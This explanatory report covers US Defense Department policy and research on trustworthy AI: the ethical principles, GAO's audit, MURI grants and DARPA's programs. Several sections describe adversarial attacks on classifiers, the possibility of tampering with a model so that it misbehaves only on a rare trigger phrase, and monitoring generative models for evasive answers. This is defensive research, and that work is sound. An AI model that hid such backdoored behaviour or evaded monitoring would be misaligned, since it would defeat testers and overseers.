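# The MURI Program and the US Defense Department's Work on Trustworthy AI

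## What does the Defense Department mean by trustworthy AI, and who is responsible for it?

The Multidisciplinary University Research Initiative (MURI) is a US Defense Department program, begun in 1985, that gives teams of university researchers about $7.5 million over five years for basic research. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), part of the same department, runs fixed-term research programs with set technical goals. Both have funded work on making AI dependable. Since September 2025 the department has also called itself the Department of War, so recent documents use either name. Pete Hegseth signs as Secretary of War, while Congress's auditors still write "Department of Defense".

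The department divides its research funding into numbered budget activities. Budget Activity 1, which funds MURI grants, is basic research, which seeks understanding without a particular product in mind. Budget Activity 2 pays for applied research directed at a known military need, and Budget Activity 3 pays for technology development, which includes building and testing components. Prototypes begin in Budget Activity 4, and the higher-numbered activities include developing systems the department intends to buy and upgrading those it already uses. A new method for proving that a neural network will behave as intended usually starts in Budget Activity 1 and doesn't help soldiers until someone has developed it to Budget Activity 4 or beyond. The department's requirements for the AI it buys partly determine whether anyone does that work.

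The Defense Department uses the term "Responsible AI" for its approach to designing, developing, deploying and using AI in line with five AI Ethical Principles, so that people can trust the result. This description comes from *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which reviews federal agencies for Congress. Officials had a practical motive as well as an ethical one, because they expected troops to adopt a system sooner if they trusted it.

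### The five principles

The principles came from the Defense Innovation Board, a committee of outside advisers whom the department asked in July 2018 to study the matter. The board held public listening sessions, interviewed ethicists, lawyers and engineers, and ran practical exercises with military leaders. It published its recommendations in October 2019, and the department adopted them, reworded, in February 2020. They cover combat and non-combat uses alike, as the Department of Defense's *DOD Adopts 5 Principles of Artificial Intelligence Ethics* explains. In plain words, the adopted versions are:

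1. Responsible. The department's people use appropriate judgment and care, and remain answerable for how they develop, deploy and use AI.
2. Equitable. The department takes deliberate steps to keep unintended bias to a minimum.
3. Traceable. The relevant people understand how a system works and how its makers built it, and can audit its methods, data and design.
4. Reliable. Each system has explicit, well-defined uses, and the department tests its safety, security and effectiveness for those uses throughout its life.
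5. Governable. A system does its intended job, can detect and avoid unintended consequences, and has a means by which it can be disengaged or shut down if it misbehaves.

None of these is a test that a system could pass or fail. The Defense Innovation Board's *AI Principles*, the long paper supporting the recommendations, is much more detailed, and readers can work out from it roughly what an engineer would have to bring to a review.

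Reliability is the closest to ordinary engineering. Engineers specify the tasks and conditions a system is for (its domain of use), show test results from within that domain, and repeat the tests after each update. The board conceded that machine learning makes this harder. If a system keeps learning while in use, its domain may be very difficult to define and traditional testing is insufficient, so some checks have to run on board during operation. There may be no ground truth to compare a model's predictions with. When several AI systems feed into one another, there may be too many possible states to test. The board also thought the evidence required should increase with the risk, from perhaps none when no life, well-being or property is at risk to a great deal when lives are.

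The board wanted tests of "safety, security, and robustness", but the department adopted "safety, security and effectiveness". The change matters because an image classifier can be effective on ordinary pictures and still fail when an adversary alters a few pixels. Such a classifier lacks robustness, which is the subject of a good part of the research on trustworthy AI. The term "security" may partly cover robustness.

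Traceability requires documentation, most of which a reviewer can check. The board suggested datasheets that record who or what the data describe, when and how the collectors gathered them, how they cleaned and labeled them, and which uses they intended. It also wanted logs of who used a system and for what. For systems that learn from a continuous stream of data, it proposed automatic tests with hypothetical cases to record how their behavior drifts. Reviews after a mission would also help, though small devices in the field may lack the storage for them. The principle also requires "appropriate understanding", which a reviewer cannot check until somebody decides who must understand what. Even complete documentation of a neural network does not explain why it gave a particular answer, a problem DARPA took up in its explainable AI program.

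The principle that AI be governable has two parts. The first is the ability to shut a system down, which an engineer can demonstrate by provoking a fault, giving the command, and timing how long the system takes to stop. The board also wanted a catalog of the ways a system might fail, designs that isolate a failing part, and systems that can recognize when they have left their domain of use and then either ask a human or halt. An agent trained by reward may learn the wrong lesson from interruptions, but the board cited work showing that some such agents can learn to behave optimally despite them. The second part is detecting and avoiding "unintended consequences". Testing for these is never complete, because a tester can try only the consequences that someone has thought to list. The board was wary even of requiring a shutdown capability, observing in a footnote that the military already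 uses non-AI systems that nobody can call back after a certain point, and that a stricter rule for AI could constrain the department.

The "responsible" principle is mostly about people. To meet it, an engineer or program manager would show who has authority over design, requirements, purchase, testing and training, and that commanders and operators had enough training and information to make an informed choice. The board worried about AI systems that react to an enemy's systems faster than people can think. It suggested safeguards modeled on the automatic halts on stock exchanges, such as a cap on the force a weapon can use or a requirement for several authorizations. The principle calls for "appropriate" human judgment, which is vague. The board defended the word by quoting the US delegation to a 2016 arms conference, which had argued that no single level of human judgment suits every weapon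 because so much depends on the weapon's function, its controls and how near civilians are. That is a fair reason for keeping a number out of the principle, but testers have nothing to measure against until each program sets its own level. The board had also wanted people to remain responsible for "outcomes", but the department dropped that word.

Equity is the vaguest of the five principles as written. The board avoided the word "fairness" because the military does not want its fights to be fair, and because the board wanted some bias, such as targeting that favors hitting combatants over civilians. Its main concern was decisions about people. A model that picks officers for promotion may learn from records of past prejudice, and the board cited an Idaho court case about a disability benefits formula that rested on flawed data and statistical errors. An engineer could show where the data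 came from, compare error rates between groups, and give people a way to dispute a result. The principle doesn't specify which groups to compare or how large a gap is too large.

The board knew that engineers could not yet produce some of this evidence. One of its twelve recommendations was that the department's research and engineering office form a MURI project on AI safety, security and robustness, as the starting point for continuous academic research.

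### From principles to offices

The department had set up its first central AI office, the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC), in 2018, and in the defense authorization act for 2019 Congress told a senior official to develop ethical and legal policies for military AI. That duty fell to the JAIC's director. A statement of principles gave the center little to enforce, however. The Department of Defense (2021) tried to supply the rest in a memorandum of May 26, in which the deputy secretary reaffirmed the principles and set six tenets for carrying them out:

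- governance, meaning clear oversight both in each component (a military service or defense agency) and across the department;
- warfighter trust, through training, testing, real-time monitoring and feedback from users;
- a product and acquisition lifecycle with tools and risk management at every stage;
- requirements validation, which puts Responsible AI into the conditions a system must meet;
- a wider ecosystem of universities, companies and allies;
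- a workforce able to do all this.

Requirements validation is the most forceful tenet because contractors build to requirements and testers test against them. A principle that never becomes a requirement can easily have no effect on what gets built. The memorandum also created a Responsible AI Working Council, with members at about the rank of colonel from across the department, and gave it 150 days, until October 2021, to finish a plan. The plan, the *Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway*, appeared in 2022 and broke the six tenets into 64 lines of effort, each assigned to an office.

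The department closed the JAIC in 2022 and gave its work to the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer (CDAO), a title that also refers to the officer's staff. Under the Pathway, the CDAO writes the guidance, offers training and tools, and oversees policy. The service or agency that owns a system is responsible for following the rules, and must find the people and money to do so. Inside the CDAO, a Responsible AI Division was to build trust through assessment, testing and monitoring. A policy branch looks for gaps in the rules, and a third branch plans to collect lessons from the services and agencies.

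The CDAO at first reported directly to the deputy secretary. In August 2025 the department moved it under Emil Michael, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering. In principle this could help research on trustworthy AI, because the same official now oversees both the science and the AI policy. The move also added a layer between the CDAO and the deputy secretary.

### The directive on autonomous weapons

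A separate, older rule, Directive 3000.09, governs autonomous weapons, which it defines as those that can select and attack targets without further human input once someone has switched them on. The directive dates from 2012, and the current version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), took effect on January 25, 2023. AI and autonomy overlap, but an old missile-defense gun may be autonomous without using machine learning, and a program that sorts personnel files may use AI without being part of a weapon.

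The directive is closer to a set of testable requirements than the principles are. Designers must build weapons so that the people using them can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" to decisions about force, and "appropriate" is again hard to test. But according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), they must also test hardware and software, provide training that covers the system's limits in realistic conditions, and build an interface "readily understandable to trained operators". Senior officials must review covered weapons before formal development and again before fielding. Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that certain officials can waive this review in cases of urgent military need. It also noted that in 2019 a department spokesperson reportedly said no weapon had yet been required to undergo the review. That could mean that nobody had built a weapon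 the rule covered, or that the rule covered too little.

On June 5, 2026, a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, ordered the department to update its 2023 directive within 90 days and, according to *Defining Autonomy* by the Washington research institute CSIS, to review it every year after that. The deadline passed in early September, but no new version seems to have become public, so the 2023 text is apparently still in force. CSIS wants the update to cover the software that combines sensor data and picks targets, as well as the drone that delivers the explosive, which would widen the rule considerably. People disagree about what "autonomous weapons" means, and Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, also prefers to revise the existing definitions. In October, Congress was considering some safeguards of its own, according to *U.S. military forges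 ahead on autonomous weaponry* (Price, 2026).

### The January 2026 strategy

The order to revise the directive followed a broader change in the department's AI strategy. In the Department of War's (2026) AI strategy, issued on January 9, Hegseth ordered every component to become "AI-first", which means redesigning work as if today's AI had existed when people first planned it. The strategy was one of three memoranda issued that day on AI, data and innovation, according to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), a law firm's alert for contractors. Hegseth also launched seven "Pace-Setting Projects", including work on swarms, battle-management agents and a platform that offers commercial AI models to three million staff, and told the CDAO to track how fast each project deploys. The department is to give users new models within 30 days of their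 public release, and will make the ability to meet that deadline a primary criterion when it buys models.

Hegseth wrote that the department must accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of ...". He listed test and evaluation among the areas where "blockers" hold back fielding, and had the under secretary for research and engineering set up a monthly Barrier Removal Board with power to waive any requirement that is not in statute. The AI Ethical Principles are based on memoranda, so the board could apparently waive requirements drawn from them.

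He also gave Responsible AI a different meaning, calling for "Hard-Nosed Realism" in place of "Utopian Idealism". He barred models with ideological "tuning" and told the department to use models free of usage limits that might restrict lawful military applications. AI companies set such limits in their terms of sale, for example by banning certain kinds of surveillance or weapons work. He gave the department 180 days to put "any lawful use" language in its contracts for AI services, and gave the CDAO 90 days to set benchmarks for a model's "objectivity".

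The unclassified memorandum neither repeals nor mentions the five principles, and the two are logically compatible, since a model with no usage limits can still pass every test of reliability. But the memorandum shifts the focus from what a system can be shown to do to what its supplier may forbid. The 30-day rule is harder to reconcile with the older policy, because a general-purpose model has no short list of well-defined uses, and a month leaves little time to write one and test the model against it. The objectivity benchmark may also be awkward, because the Defense Innovation Board noted in 2019 that every AI system carries some bias from its makers' choices and called continual emphasis on complete objectivity misleading.

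The department argues for speed because it sees military AI as a race in which using an old model is itself dangerous. *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) reports Michael's argument that the department historically deployed too little AI. GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document* quotes his summary: "Speed defines victory in the AI era." The strategy also implies that early use improves safety, because operators will find a system's faults in days, while a formal process might take years. This is plausible for office software but much less so for a weapon, because someone may be killed before the fault is found.

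Senator Ruben Gallego raised roughly this objection when he wrote to Hegseth about the planned revision of Directive 3000.09. Gallego (2026) warned that weaker reviews could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths. He also warned that an adversary might trick a hastily fielded system into causing such an incident, in the hope that the host country would close its bases or airspace to US forces, and he asked what safeguards would prevent this. If he is right, poor assurance would reduce the advantage the military expects from fielding systems quickly.

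The department's new position on usage limits also led to a dispute in 2026 with Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, which the department designated a supply chain risk. Anthropic challenged the designation in court and on October 13 asked the full federal appeals court in Washington to rehear the case, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026). The department would not comment on pending litigation.

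### What the auditors found in October 2026

GAO published its audit the day after Anthropic's filing. A Senate committee had requested it in 2024, and the work took two years. The auditors read the department's guidance, interviewed officials, and surveyed ten components about one use of AI each. The ten included five armed services, Special Operations Command and Cyber Command. The department had reported 378 uses by February 2026, and officials thought the true number was probably higher. GAO cautioned that the ten cases do not represent all of the department's uses of AI. The survey ran from June to August 2025, before Hegseth's strategy, so its results do not reflect the strategy's effects.

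Nine of the ten components had set up oversight bodies in their guidance or begun to, and seven had done the same for oversight activities. The results for individual systems were weaker. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reports that four respondents said no requirement for their system matched the Responsible AI tenets. Four had not identified operational risks. Seven expected continuous monitoring of the system's outputs after deployment, and the other three did not know whether there would be any. The lack of matching requirements is probably the most telling result, since the 2021 memorandum was meant to reach engineers through requirements. The Marine Corps said it could not get Responsible AI tools in its classified environment, and the Air Force found that companies' proprietary models revealed too little about their data and algorithms,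 which makes traceability very hard to achieve whatever the policy.

A 2023 memorandum authorized ten Responsible AI positions at the CDAO, including an ethicist. Only three were filled in February 2026, a figure that Oliverio (2026) also reports in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*, and officials thought they were unlikely to fill the rest while the office was restructuring. The Working Council did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials attributed this to other work, including a toolkit for generative AI, but staff in four components told GAO that the council could have helped with problems they had during those months. In April 2026, about four years after the Pathway came out, 29 of its 64 lines of effort were unfinished.

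GAO recommended that the CDAO give the council a charter, with set roles and a meeting schedule, and address the division's staff shortage. The department agreed to both recommendations by email. Both remain open, and GAO has given no date for their completion. GAO also suggested that Congress consider ordering the department to carry out older recommendations on AI collaboration and the AI workforce. One of these was to set a timeline for defining who belongs to that workforce. The department had only partly agreed to it, had said it needed more money, and had not updated GAO by September 2025.

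## What has MURI funded on trustworthy AI?

MURI awards every grant under a published topic, so the program covers trustworthy AI only as far as its topics do. A government program officer, known as the topic chief, writes each topic for the Army Research Office, the Office of Naval Research, or the Air Force Office of Scientific Research (AFOSR). The Defense Innovation Board could recommend a MURI project on AI safety in 2019, but it would begin only if one of these offices wrote a topic for it and a university team won the competition.

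### How the offices choose

For fiscal 2026 the Air Force office published five topics, the Army eight and the Navy nine. Most had nothing to do with AI. One concerned signals in fungal networks, and another materials for hypersonic flight. According to the Department of Defense's call for proposals, only US universities could receive the money, typically up to $1.5 million a year per grant. Companies, defense laboratories and foreign institutions could join a team but needed another source of funds.

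A team usually starts with a white paper of up to four pages that describes the research problem, approach, people and rough cost. The topic chief reads it, alone or with a panel of government experts, and tells the team informally whether a full proposal is worth writing. Occasionally the chief suggests a change of partners. The full proposal contains up to 25 pages of technical argument. The chief and other government scientists judge its scientific merit, how far it could advance fundamental understanding, and its relevance to the department. They also consider the investigators, facilities, cost, and the team's links with defense laboratories and industry. Outside consultants may advise them, but only government staff may decide.

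The same official, the topic chief, writes the topic, screens the initial proposals, helps judge the final ones and then manages the grant. This gives a project continuity and an expert reader. It also means a problem that no topic chief finds interesting may go without MURI money for years.

The 22 topics drew 451 white papers. Reviewers narrowed these to 74 full proposals and chose 20 winners, according to Newsroom America's *Department of War Awards $150 Million to 20 University Research Teams* (2026), which carried the department's announcement of October 29. About 16 percent of white papers led to a full proposal, 27 percent of full proposals won, and 4.4 percent of white papers ended in a grant. These rates are slightly off if any team skipped the white paper, which was optional. The awards total $150 million, though the department had expected to spend about $170 million. The round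 was also smaller than that of fiscal 2021, when 25 teams shared $179 million, according to the Department of Defense's *DoD Announces Fiscal Year 2021 University Research Funding Awards* (2021).

Two of the 22 topics, or 9 percent, were directly about the reliability or ethics of AI. Three more involved AI for other purposes: structured vocabularies for machine learning, brain-inspired models for robots, and machines that keep improving at skilled tasks. A generous count that included all five would raise the share to 23 percent. Neither figure is a share of the funding, because the department may fund several proposals under one topic and none under another.

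The call also required proposals to be for basic research. A team could propose to study why neural networks fail when conditions change, for instance, but not to develop a better targeting system. The department normally puts no restrictions on publishing unclassified basic research, so both civilian developers and adversaries can use a MURI team's methods.

### Moral competence in robots

In 2014 the Office of Naval Research gave a MURI grant to researchers at Tufts, Brown, Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, Georgetown and Yale to study what a robot would need to act morally. According to Tufts University's website for the project, *Moral Competence in Computational Architectures for Robots*, psychologists would study how people represent moral norms and decide whom to blame, and computer scientists would turn the findings into software that a robot could run.

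They planned this software in layers. The lowest and fastest would only flag a situation as ethically charged. The next would reason by a mixture of deduction and analogy, and the higher layers would use slower, more expressive logics that can represent what someone believes or is obliged to do. The robot would also have to justify its decisions in English, with a proof or an argument. Some of the resulting papers deal with how a robot can reject an instruction or learn norms that vary with context, and how it should act when norms conflict and the outcome is uncertain.

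A robot that can give a proof of its decision would partly satisfy the department's principle of traceability, since a reviewer could check each step. But a proof shows only that the decision follows from the norms and facts the robot started with. If the robot misidentifies a farmer as a soldier from its camera images, it may still have a valid proof that it should attack the farmer.

The project's psychological results are easier to assess. In two online experiments with 316 participants in total, the team compared how people judge a human and a robot in the same dilemma. The agent could either do nothing and let four people die, or save them by sacrificing one person. Participants judged whether the sacrifice was permissible, whether it was wrong, and how much blame the agent deserved.

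Participants expected the robot more than the human to sacrifice one person to save four, and they blamed the robot more than the human for not doing so. They generally thought the sacrifice was permissible for a human too, but they blamed the human more for making it than for doing nothing. *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?*, by Bertram Malle and Matthias Scheutz, reports three further studies that found the same asymmetry. Both researchers also worked on the first experiments, so a replication by an outside group would be stronger evidence. Responses to a hypothetical dilemma are also a poor guide to how people would react to a real death.

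Still, the finding bears on a common idea in safety engineering, that a machine in doubt should stop and wait for a person. If the public especially blames robots for failing to act, commanders may come under pressure to field machines that don't wait. However, the experiments measured what people expect of robots, which doesn't settle what a robot ought to do.

### Learning during a single flight

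In 2018 AFOSR gave a $7.5 million MURI grant to a team led by Ufuk Topcu at the University of Texas at Austin, with members at Northeastern and Princeton, to work on cases in which a drone must quickly relearn how to fly. Cockrell School of Engineering's *Creating Truly Autonomous Systems is the Goal* (2018) gives the example of a drone that loses part of a wing. Its control software relies on a model of how the aircraft responds to commands, and the damage makes that model wrong. Most machine learning needs a great deal of data, but the drone may have only seconds to learn. The practical aim was to lose fewer drones in emergencies and to have a drone detect when the damage is fatal.

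The team proposed to make up for the lack of data with what it called side information, such as the laws of physics, the context of the mission, and known features of the equations that describe the aircraft. AFOSR's *Verifiable, Control-Oriented Learning On The Fly* divides the work into learning, verification, and the two combined with control. The learning part would use data and side information to put limits on what the software doesn't know. The verification part would check whether a way of flying leaves the aircraft able to continue safely, and estimate how likely it is to fail within a relevant period. In the third part, the team would develop strategies that balance learning how the aircraft behaves against keeping it in the air.

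A case with one variable shows how a system can have a guarantee about something it barely knows. Let x be the state of the system, perhaps how far it has drifted from its intended course. The state changes at the rate

x' = f(x) + u

where u is the control that the software chooses and f is an unknown function describing the damaged system. The software must keep x from rising above 0.1. It has a single measurement, f(0) = 1, and one item of side information: f changes by at most 2 for each unit of x.

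At x = 0.1 the system is 0.1 units from the point of measurement, so f can differ from 1 by at most 2 × 0.1 = 0.2, and f(0.1) is between 0.8 and 1.2. If the software sets u = -1.2, then x' is between -0.4 and 0, so x can't rise above 0.1. The software can therefore enforce this limit without knowing exactly what f is. The same control is enough everywhere between 0 and 0.1, because f is at most 1.2 there as well.

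New data narrow the range. Suppose that at x = 0.1, with u = -1.2, the software observes x' = -0.3. Then f(0.1) must be 0.9. Before this observation, f(0.2) could have been anything from 0.6 to 1.4, so the software would have needed u = -1.4 to be sure of stopping a rise at 0.2. Now f(0.2) must be within 0.2 of f(0.1), which puts it between 0.7 and 1.1, so u = -1.1 is enough.

Verification matters when the controls are weak. Suppose the damage means that u can go no lower than -1.1, and the software has only its first measurement. It can no longer guarantee that x will stop at 0.1, because f might be 1.2 there. But f is at most 1.1 at x = 0.05, so the software can still guarantee that x stays at or below 0.05, provided it acts before x passes that point. Measuring f farther out might show that x can safely go higher, but the system would have to leave the region where it has a guarantee to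 take the measurement. The last part of the project was meant to address this conflict between learning and safety.

All of this depends on the assumed bound. If f can change by 5 per unit of x, then f(0.1) may be as high as 1.5. With u = -1.2, the state could then rise at a rate of 0.3 and pass the limit, even though every step of the calculation was correct. A measurement can disprove the bound, but no finite number of measurements can prove that it holds everywhere. For example, finding f(0.05) = 1.2 would disprove it, because f would have changed by 4 per unit of x.

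Engineers could choose a larger bound to be safe. With a bound of 5, though, the software would need u = -1.5 to be sure of stopping at 0.1, and a damaged aircraft may not have that much control left. If the bound is too cautious, the software can guarantee nothing useful. According to AFOSR's description, the algorithms would measure this kind of trade-off, weighing the strength of a guarantee against the data, side information and computing it requires. Choosing a bound is particularly hard for a damaged aircraft, because one worked out for an intact wing may not apply to a broken one. Both accounts of the project describe plans, and neither reports a flight test.

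### Attacks on what a system has learned

The Texas team was mainly concerned with accidents. An Army MURI grant at the University of Pennsylvania also deals with deliberate attempts to make a system fail. *Robust Concept Learning and Lifelong Adaptation Against Adversarial Attacks (ARO MURI)* uses "adversarial" to describe both malicious changes, such as tampering with an image, and innocent ones, such as dust on a lens, a rotated picture or the change from day to night. Either kind can affect the training data or the inputs a finished system receives. Current methods tend to perform substantially worse in all these cases.

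The Pennsylvania team proposed to draw on how children learn. Children build new concepts on old ones, using shapes, causes and relations between things. An ordinary image classifier might recognize a truck by a texture that a few altered pixels can disguise. A system that looks for wheels, a cab and a cargo bed in the right arrangement should be harder to fool, because an attacker would have to hide or fake several features consistently.

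This makes the system depend more on its basic concepts, which may also fail when the environment changes. If a system can't recognize a wheel in deep mud, it may miss every vehicle. Partly for this reason, the team planned to work on verifying and monitoring what a system has learned, as well as on the learning itself. The project description doesn't include how much the approach has improved robustness.

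In the fiscal 2021 round, the Army also funded research on teams of people and software agents that defend computer networks. Software can cut an infected computer off from a network faster than any person could, but an attacker might trick it into cutting off a healthy one. A robust classifier would solve only part of this problem, because the human partner also has to know when to overrule the software. Overruling it too often would lose the advantage of speed.

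### Two topics for fiscal 2026

The Navy's topic "Evaluation and Monitoring of Large-Scale Generative AI" is fairly close to what the Defense Innovation Board had recommended. The topic chief described generative models as "quite unreliable" and gave several reasons they are hard to test. Testers may have no correct answer to compare a model's output with, as the board had also noted, and the same input can give different outputs. Human graders are subjective, and only a handful of companies can afford enough of them. Some outputs may soon be too advanced for people to judge, yet letting models evaluate themselves might create what the chief called an "AI Frankenstein".

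The Navy wants rigorous ways to evaluate any pre-trained model quickly, and to monitor it continuously afterward. The topic chief tentatively listed five properties to test:

1. Reliability. The model's answers are accurate, judged against the truth where testers know it.
2. Robustness. The answers stay consistent when the wording of a prompt changes.
3. Trustworthiness. The answers don't mislead, since misleading answers could be a sign of hidden bias or tampering.
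4. Expertise. This is the scope of the solutions the model can offer.
5. Helpfulness. This may include giving useful steps toward a solution that the model can't reach at first.

The proposed tests follow an analogy with medicine. Doctors can detect brain disorders without fully understanding how the brain works, and a battery of tests might likewise reveal that a model is prone to hallucination, or making up plausible falsehoods. Researchers might also record the model's internal activity and look for patterns that accompany hallucinations or evasive answers. Other suggestions include using AI systems as graders and recruiting many thousands of human graders, whose verdicts researchers could combine using social choice theory, the study of how to turn individual judgments into a group decision.

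Robustness is probably the easiest of the five to measure, because measuring it doesn't require knowing the correct answer. A tester can ask one question in twenty different ways and count how often the answers agree. But a model may give the same wrong answer twenty times, so the result means little without a test of reliability. Trustworthiness looks much harder to measure, because someone can tamper with a model so that it misbehaves only in response to a rare phrase that no tester would think to try. The medical analogy doesn't apply here, since brain disorders aren't designed to evade neurological exams. Continuous monitoring might do better, because it would still be running when the phrase appeared.

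Another difficulty is that researchers need the model itself to study its internal activity, and the most capable models belong to companies, which can't receive MURI money. A university team could study models that anyone can download, but its findings might not apply to the closed models the department buys, which the Air Force has already found hard to inspect. If the research succeeded, the department would have an obvious use for it under the 30-day rule in its January 2026 strategy.

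The Air Force's topic, "Ethical Constructs and Adaptive Learning Systems", covers the same subject as the 2014 Navy grant. Its topic chiefs want mathematical methods that would let a learning system interpret ethical rules and adapt them to different settings. The methods must work quickly and on small platforms. They warn against assuming that machine ethics will mirror human ethics, and point to evidence that people perceive ethical behavior differently in humans and in robots, as the Tufts team's experiments had shown.

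The references in the topic include a 2009 report on an "ethical governor" to restrain lethal action by autonomous systems and a paper on control barrier functions. A control barrier function is closely related to the one-variable case above. An engineer writes down a quantity that stays positive while the system is safe, such as 0.1 - x, and the software picks controls that keep it from falling below zero. There is no obvious quantity like this for ethics. The topic chiefs recognized this, writing that ethics "are not rigorously defined and delimited" and doubting that minimizing a numerical risk is the right approach. If researchers can't find a suitable quantity, the mathematics of safe control will be of limited help.

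The topic also cites the department's 2020 principles and its 2022 Pathway, yet the chiefs said that questions of bias, fairness and transparency "are not of interest here". This excludes most of the equitable principle and a good part of traceability. The exclusion makes some sense because the program is meant to attempt what nobody has done before and many researchers already work on bias and transparency, though those problems remain unsolved. The chiefs also listed explainability as a research aim, and it is hard to see how a team could pursue that while ignoring transparency. They accepted that a team might not fully validate its methods during the grant, so the project could end with an untested theory of machine ethics.

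It is unclear whether either topic led to a grant. The October announcement, as Newsroom America carried it, names none of the 20 winning teams, and no award under either topic seems to have become public by early December 2026. With 22 topics and only 20 awards, at least two topics must have received nothing.

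## What did DARPA's programs on explainable, assured and attack-resistant AI find?

DARPA has funded research on several of the problems in the MURI topics, but it manages the work much more closely. Each program has a single manager and sets goals that teams must meet in each phase. In *Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD)*, a 2019 call for research on protecting AI from deliberate deception, DARPA expected to pay several teams to develop defenses and one to build a shared test platform. No organization could do both, and a government evaluator would run the tests, so no team would evaluate its own work. Teams had a monthly call with the program manager and a review about every six months. DARPA could also fund teams one phase at a time, which would let it drop weak teams.

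DARPA still described GARD as basic research, and military datasets were outside its scope. Bruce Draper, who later managed the program, said in the Open Source Initiative's *How to secure AI systems* that universities did most of the work. GARD differed from MURI mainly in who decided what counted as success.

| | MURI grant | DARPA program (GARD) |
|---|---|---|
| Money | About $7.5 million per team | No set amount; depends on the proposals and the funds available |
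| Length | Five years | Four years, in phases of 12, 18 and 18 months |
| Legal instrument | Grant | Contract, grant, cooperative agreement, or a more flexible "other transaction" |
| Who sets the goals | The topic chief writes the topic, and the team proposes its own aims | DARPA sets numerical targets for each phase |
| What teams deliver | Mainly published research | Papers, source code, data, test results and a test platform |

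### Explainable AI

The Explainable AI program (XAI) was scheduled to run from fiscal 2017 to fiscal 2021, according to Gunning's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2017). It was meant to help users answer questions such as "Why did you do that?" and "When can I trust you?" *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, by Gunning and Aha, describes the goal as AI that people could understand and "appropriately" trust, so an explanation that persuades someone to accept a wrong answer would be a failure.

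Some teams changed neural networks to learn features a person could recognize. Others replaced them with models with a more readable structure, such as models of cause and effect. Still others experimented on a finished model to infer a simpler one that behaves roughly the same way. This can work on a model that nobody can look inside, but the simpler model may be wrong in the unusual cases where a user needs help.

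*Explainable AI (XAI)*, a set of slides by program manager Turek, reports that the program's user studies had 12,700 participants. About 10,800 worked through a study on their own, often online, and researchers guided the other 1,900. Participants preferred systems that gave explanations, but the explanations improved their performance only when a task was hard enough for people to need them. Explanations were most useful when the AI was wrong or the case was unusual. The mental effort of interpreting them could make people do worse.

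In one study, researchers from Rutgers University and GE Healthcare showed radiologists examples chosen to explain why an algorithm had or hadn't diagnosed a collapsed lung. The radiologists could then predict the algorithm's answer better than they could judge whether the lung had collapsed. That could help them notice when the algorithm is likely to be wrong, but it doesn't by itself improve a diagnosis.

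Druce, Niehaus and colleagues (2021), in *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models*, described a more elaborate test. They asked experienced players of the video game StarCraft II to defend a base with two squads of marines. A player could control both squads or hand one to an AI agent. The researchers deliberately made the agent perform badly in about a third of the attacks. For example, it stopped fighting whenever an enemy was in the bottom left of the map and the number of marines was odd.

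Participants played alone, then with the agent, and then with the agent again after studying explanations of its moves. Their scores and understanding of the agent improved after the explanations, and the researchers found no evidence of a significant improvement without explanations. Some players used their own marines to draw enemies out of the bottom left. But a planted fault follows a short rule that an explanation can reveal, and the faults of a real neural network may not. The players also had a guided tutorial and read explanations aloud several times, which soldiers may not have time to do. Even then, some rejected correct explanations because they thought a human would never fail that way.

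An earlier failure by the same team may be more instructive. The researchers had trained an agent to play Amidar, an arcade game in which the player covers a board while avoiding enemies. The agent seemed to dodge enemies skillfully, but the software meant to explain its moves produced nonsense. The researchers eventually suspected that the problem was the agent. When they removed the enemies or marked part of the board as already covered, its score plummeted. The agent had memorized good moves for familiar situations, so an explanation such as "it turned west to avoid the enemy" would have been false, however clear. Trying to explain the agent's moves had revealed a weakness that was not apparent from its high scores.

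*Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) argues that most explanations make users more satisfied, even when the explanations are poor or wrong. If so, the preference XAI's participants expressed is weak evidence that the explanations were useful. Researchers at MIT Lincoln Laboratory also found that developers often don't test explainable AI on people. User satisfaction is probably an even less reliable measure for large language models, which can justify a wrong answer as fluently as a right one. Shymanski and colleagues want more emphasis on explanations that people can act on. For a language model, a suitable test might be whether its explanations help users catch its mistakes.

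### Assured Autonomy

A person can't check every decision that an aircraft's software makes, however good the explanations are. DARPA's Assured Autonomy program sought safety evidence that engineers could check largely by machine. *Assured Autonomy* (2022), a summary from the Pentagon's operational testing office (DOT&E), describes the aim as "continual assurance". Engineers would provide provisional evidence when they designed a system, then monitor and update that evidence as the system and its surroundings changed.

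Several research groups worked on the same example, experimental Boeing software that steers an aircraft along the middle of a runway or taxiway. A neural network uses a camera image to estimate how far the aircraft is from the centerline and at what angle it is pointing, and a conventional controller uses these estimates to steer. *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (2020) set the limit for straying from the centerline at 2 meters on either side, which gives a pass-or-fail test that the department's ethical principles do not provide.

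Proving that the software will pass is difficult because nobody can mathematically define every image the camera might take. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) avoids this problem by assuming at first that the network's estimates could be arbitrarily wrong. The controller and the aircraft's movements are much easier to model, so researchers can work out which estimates would be safe. Suppose the aircraft is 1.5 meters to the right of the line. An estimate of 1 meter to the right is fairly harmless because the controller will still steer left, but an estimate of 1 meter to the left is dangerous because the controller will steer farther right. This proves that the aircraft will stay within the limit as long as the network avoids the dangerous errors.

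Engineers can look for those errors before the system is in use. In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020) used software to search a flight simulator for conditions that made the system fail. In some of these conditions, the aircraft strayed far from the centerline or even left the runway. The team also used its tools to retrain the network. But a search like this can't show that no failures remain.

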